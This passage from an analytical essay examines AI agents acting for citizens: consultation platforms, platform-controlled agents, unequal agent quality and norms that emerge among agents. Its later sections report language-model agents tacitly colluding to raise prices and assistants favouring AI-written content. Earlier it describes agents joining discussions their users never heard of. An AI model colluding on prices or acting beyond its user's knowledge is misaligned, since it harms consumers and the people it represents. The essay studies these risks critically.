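Low and colleagues have run a public platform, Habermolt, where agents discuss questions on behalf of absent users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps a written memory of the user's views, and can then join discussions on its own. The agents write opinions, propose joint statements and rank them, and the platform selects a winner from the rankings. By May 2026, Habermolt had hosted 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions.

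Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic. Average similarity was 0.745 for opinions written from memory and 0.649 for those written after interviews, on a measure where identical texts score 1. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions, which suggests that the model's own tendencies contributed to the similarity.

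Users could edit or withdraw anything their agent had written, and the platform emailed them weekly about something the agent had done. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only eight revised one. The rest may have been satisfied with the opinions, or may not have read them. When a user corrected her agent's memory, the opinions it had already submitted on similar questions did not change.

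Better prediction would fix some of these problems, but it would not give an agent the right to speak for a citizen. A man may know exactly how his wife will vote, but he is not allowed to cast her vote. A lawyer can represent her client even when she makes an argument he would never have thought of. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, describes this relationship in Thomas Hobbes's terms, in which the representative is the "actor" and the person who owns the representative's words and deeds is the "author". A person becomes the author of an act by authorising it, however well or badly the actor predicts her views.

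Park and colleagues' participants agreed to take part in research, not to let simulations answer public consultations for them. A council could use simulated residents much as it uses a poll, to get an early idea of likely objections, but it could not honestly claim to have consulted anyone. Habermolt's users did give permission, but it was so general that an agent could join discussions its user had never heard of. Permission is more meaningful if the user chooses the topic, sees the text before it becomes official and can withdraw it. Meeting these conditions takes some of the user's time, which limits how far agents can extend participation.

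### Agents that belong to someone else

A citizen may authorise her agent carefully and still not control it. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, distinguish agents that act only for their users from platform agents, which a large company controls and designs for its own benefit. Their worry about platform agents can be set out in four steps:

1. People will come to use one general agent for most of what they do online.
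2. Whoever controls that agent can observe what they do, influence what they see and prevent actions that break its rules.
3. The companies best placed to supply such agents have commercial interests that differ from their users'.
4. Users will find it hard to leave.

If all four hold, a few unelected companies will govern much more of people's lives than they do now. Lazar and Cuéllar regard this as a loss of self-government because citizens would have less say over the terms on which they live together.

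The first step is a forecast, and people may end up using several agents for different purposes. The second is the main difference from existing platforms. A social network can enforce its rules only on its own site, while the owner of a general agent could enforce them in every application the agent uses. Suppose a tenant asks her agent to help organise a rent strike and it refuses because the company's policy forbids helping people break contracts. She could still do the work by hand, but the agent would refuse to help with it in her email, in her spreadsheets and on the booking page for a meeting room.

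*The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) argues that a system optimised for a platform's profit cannot also be its user's trusted agent. This is too strong, because a company funded by subscriptions loses money when dissatisfied customers leave, so its interests and theirs partly coincide. But users often can't tell when they have reason to be dissatisfied. If an agent recommends an energy tariff, the customer doesn't know whether a commission moved it up the list. Holding AI agents to the loyalty that the law expects of human agents would therefore require practical measures, such as disclosing payments and having outsiders test whether sponsorship changes the advice. Kapoor and colleagues also suggest running agents on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud.

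On the fourth step, they point out that an agent learns about its user over years, so a replacement would serve her worse at first. They recommend common technical standards, public access to computing power and independent models, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors. A right to take the agent's memory to another provider would help too, much as keeping a phone number makes changing networks easier.

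Even a loyal agent is of little use if websites block it. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. The agent would have to disclose its purpose and whom it represents, and a platform could restrict it only to prevent a concrete harm, by the mildest effective means. American law currently gives platforms much more freedom to restrict agents. Pattison and colleagues read a preliminary injunction in Amazon's case against Perplexity as a step towards requiring agents to have permission from both the user and the platform.

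One argument for letting agents use services on people's behalf is that an agent only exercises a right its user already has. This is persuasive as long as the agent does roughly what the user could do herself. Agents can overwhelm a service with requests, but a limit that applies to everyone would prevent this without banning agents. The case for access is strongest for public bodies, because a benefits claimant can't switch to another council the way a shopper can switch shops.

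### Paid agents, free agents and none

Even if citizens control their own agents, those agents may be very unequal. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes differences in whether people have an agent, how good it is and how many they can run. Companies may offer basic agents cheaply and charge more for better planning or reliability. Wealthier people could then get better results from hospitals or courts, and people without an agent could struggle if public services start to assume everyone has one.

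People may not notice that they have a worse agent. Baronchelli describes Project Deal, a week-long market that Anthropic ran in December 2025, in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees. Some runs randomly assigned each person a stronger or weaker model. Those with the stronger model earned more as sellers and paid less as buyers. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker one. Yet people with the weaker agent rated their deals as almost equally fair, because they never saw what the stronger agent might have got them.

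People without an agent may face a further disadvantage. Baronchelli cites experiments by Laurito and colleagues in which AI assistants chose between comparable products or papers. The assistants favoured those described by a language model more than human judges did. If agents sort job applications or grant proposals, an applicant who writes her own may lose out for that reason alone.

Whether a good free agent solves the problem depends on what people use it for. A benefits office should pay everyone who qualifies, so one claimant's better appeal need not reduce what another receives. If free agents raised the success rate of valid appeals from 20% to 50%, that would be a large gain even if paid agents reached 60%. On a waiting list for social housing, however, one person can move up only if someone else moves down, so improving the free agent does little good if the paid one improves as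 much.

Sharp and colleagues suggest that agents provided for the public good could fill in forms and look for benefits that people haven't claimed. If a council supplied such an agent, the agent would have to help claimants challenge the council that pays for it. Legal aid lawyers face a similar tension, and a public agent would need comparable independence.

### Rules that nobody wrote

Baronchelli's main concern is what happens when these agents deal with one another. He builds on the forecast in *Virtual Agent Economies* that a market of agents will emerge without anyone designing it. A person authorises each agent's bargain, but thousands of bargains together produce going prices, standard terms and shared expectations of what counts as a serious offer. These limit what everyone can agree to, though nobody authorised them.

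Experiments suggest that agents can coordinate without any agreement between their owners. In a simulated market, Calvano and colleagues found that simple learning programs came to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found the same with agents built on language models, and small changes to harmless-looking instructions altered how far prices rose. Baronchelli and colleagues rewarded agents for choosing the same name as a partner. The group could develop a strong preference for one name even when no agent had that preference on its own, so inspecting the agents one by one would not have revealed it.

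This might affect the tenant when she looks for a new flat. If landlords' agents reply faster to applicants who share a year of bank records, tenants' agents may start to offer them. Soon an application without the records may get no reply, even though no law requires them and no company decided to demand them. The landlord could point to normal practice, and the developer of the tenant's agent could say that sharing the records gave her the best chance of a flat.

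Much of social life already follows rules that nobody set, such as English grammar or the going rent in a town. Few people think grammar needs an author, but the lack of one becomes a political problem when a rule harms people who have nobody to appeal to. Agents could make such problems more common because they can establish a practice quickly and because copies of a few models may all react alike.

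Baronchelli thinks that several large platforms, each governing its own agents strictly, are more likely than a single sovereign of the kind Hobbes proposed, and that nobody would be able to settle disputes between them. He would prefer something closer to market regulation, where different institutions hold different powers. He also asks whether a person harmed by the combined effect of many agents can reach someone with the authority to remedy the harm.

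For the tenant, that could be a housing regulator with the power to forbid requests for bank records, whether or not anyone had agreed to make them. Competition law would be a poor substitute if it required proof of an agreement, since there was none. The regulator would also need data on many applications, because any single one would look like the tenant's free choice.
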